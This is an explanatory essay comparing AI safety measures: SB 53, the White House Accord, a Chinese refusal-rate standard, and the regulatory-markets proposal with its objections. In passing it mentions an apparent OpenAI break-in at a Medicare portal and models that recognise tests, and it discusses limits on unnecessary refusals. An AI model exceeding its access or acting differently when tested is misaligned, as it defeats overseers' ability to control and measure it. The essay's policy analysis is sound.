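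California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a company's promises binding, but the company decides what to promise, so one that wrote a lax framework and followed it would comply.

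SB 53 also covers few of the harms that the market neglects. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Scam letters and fake sexual images fall far below that threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but most of the types of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal, which hurt nobody, would probably not have counted as one.

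China comes much closer to setting a numerical floor on built-in controls. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard for generative AI services that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on unnecessary refusals would help people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as nurses and novelists. But a model that just passes still answers one in twenty of the forbidden test questions. The forbidden topics also include political ones, since Chinese rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the cost and quality of the models.

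### What Washington has agreed with the companies

The US federal government has mostly relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the White House Accord, in which companies promised internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding" and says it leaves room for later federal legislation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

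The Accord had no dates at first. In early December, its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

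The Accord therefore asks for controls as well as disclosure, whereas SB 53 asks for controls only indirectly. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and the government has no power to punish one that misses a deadline. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start" and said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

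The value of those reports will depend on who writes them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid a strict one unless someone else sets the auditor's standards.

Two earlier federal measures concern access more than controls. An executive order in June 2026 gave the government 30 days to review powerful models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In August, after meeting with leading AI companies, the administration adopted a voluntary framework that it has not published, which displeased smaller developers (Nolan,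 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

Congress has not passed a general safety floor for AI models. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. This would make testing a legal condition for selling those models, and neither SB 53 nor the Accord imposes such a condition. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

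| Measure | Whom it covers | Controls in the model | Disclosure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 calculations | Required for systemic risks, but providers choose them | To regulators, downstream firms and partly the public | Fines of up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Only those that the company has promised | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
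| White House Accord | Six companies | Promised, at a level each company sets | A timetable for controls, and audit reports to the board | None |
| Chinese standard | Providers of generative AI services in China | Minimum refusal rates in tests | Safety assessments for the authorities | Supports binding government rules |

None of the three Western measures specifies how often an AI model may fail. They are quite different from the floors in the economic models, where the law sets a safety level and every firm meets it.

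### Letting private regulators compete

Governments have good reason not to name a required safety level, because they often don't know how to test for it. But if they leave the details to industry, companies end up making decisions about values that voters should control. Hadfield and Clark call the first problem a technical deficit and the second a democratic deficit. Hadfield is a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

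Their solution is a market in regulation. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, after checking that their methods achieve this outcome. Every AI company in the field must then hire one of these regulators, which can set requirements and collect fines. AI companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete to do the job more cheaply and with less disruption. The government checks the results and can take away a licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

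Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing models for help with biological weapons. In their example, the government announces a date by which developers of the most capable models, open or closed, must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. It appoints a group of experts to decide which firms qualify. At first the experts apply a general principle: a firm's tests should justify high confidence that attackers can't get useful help from the model. They re-examine the firms often and replace the principle with more exact requirements as they learn what works. Testing firms that find better methods can win more business, so investors have a reason to fund them.

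Under the Accord, each company hires an auditor and writes the standards for its own controls. In a regulatory market, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, but it must choose a firm that the government has approved and can dismiss.

Private regulators might please their clients instead of the government. Hadfield and Clark point out that credit-rating agencies approved bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and that weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration preceded the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But they argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose competitors that cheat. They concede that none of this helps if the government doesn't want to enforce its rules.

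The small number of leading providers makes the problem worse. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators. If the six signatories of the Accord were the only clients and five regulators shared them, most regulators would have a single client. A regulator that failed its only client's model could lose all its income. The arrangement looks more promising downstream, where thousands of firms use AI in banking, hiring or medicine and no regulator depends on a single firm. But if the floor worked only downstream and was weak, it would be the kind that Laufer and colleagues warn about.

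### The main objections

Complying with rules takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue because a report or an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the business. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that putting all the requirements on downstream firms could burden "the 'little guy'" and slow the spread of the technology. Lawmakers can reduce the burden by placing most duties on providers, whose work reaches every customer. SB 53 also exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties. That is reasonable for paperwork but less so for dangerous abilities, since a start-up's model could help a poisoner as much as a large company's, and the start-up could pay less compensation. A better exemption would depend on what a model can do. Small developers' complaints about the unpublished federal framework suggest that even a lenient system can be hard on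 them if they can't find out what it requires.

Established companies may also welcome a floor because it keeps competitors out. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, a newcomer with a weaker safety limit than the leader's can catch up with less data, whereas one with the same limit never quite can. But this advantage comes from being less safe, so a law that preserved it would give up some of the protection the law was meant to provide. Lawmakers can instead help newcomers by paying part of the cost of safety work, as in Tsoy's subsidy, or by providing free tests, much as central banks gave away their banknote detector. They can also let companies meet the floor by any method that works, so that newcomers need not copy the leaders' expensive methods.

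Rules can also become outdated quickly. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 calculations covered almost no models in early 2025, but the number above it is growing fast. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. The Chinese standard requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which will do little to stop a request that avoids them. The EU and California foresaw some of this, so the Commission can change the Act's threshold without a new law, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. Hadfield and Clark's approach would let regulators replace a test as soon as they had a better one. But someone still has to measure the outcome under a rule about outcomes, and models that recognise tests make this harder every year.

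A country that sets a floor can't easily enforce it on developers elsewhere. If strict rules made domestic models more expensive or less useful, customers could switch to foreign ones, and many already use Chinese open-weight models. The EU therefore applies its duties to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. This works best against a company that wants European customers and has revenue to lose.

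Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators could make it easier for companies to sell AI systems in many countries. In their example, seven regulators check facial-recognition systems by different methods, and each country decides which of them to trust. A company can then hire one regulator that several countries accept. The governments don't have to agree on rules, which Hadfield and Clark consider an advantage when the United States and China are rivals.

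A floor on downstream firms also helps here, as long as it isn't the only one. A travel agency that built its chatbot on a foreign open-weight model would have to make the finished product as safe as any other, even if the model's developer ignored the law. In Tsoy's game, with a floor of 15, the agency would have to collect 14 examples itself instead of relying on a provider that had already done the work. It might then decide that using the free model would cost more overall than paying that provider.

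A legal safety floor would protect the agency's travellers, but it would do nothing about a swindler who downloads the same model to his own computer, because he has no product to certify and no provider to cut him off. To protect the pensioner from him, a government would have to act elsewhere, for example at the bank that transfers her savings.
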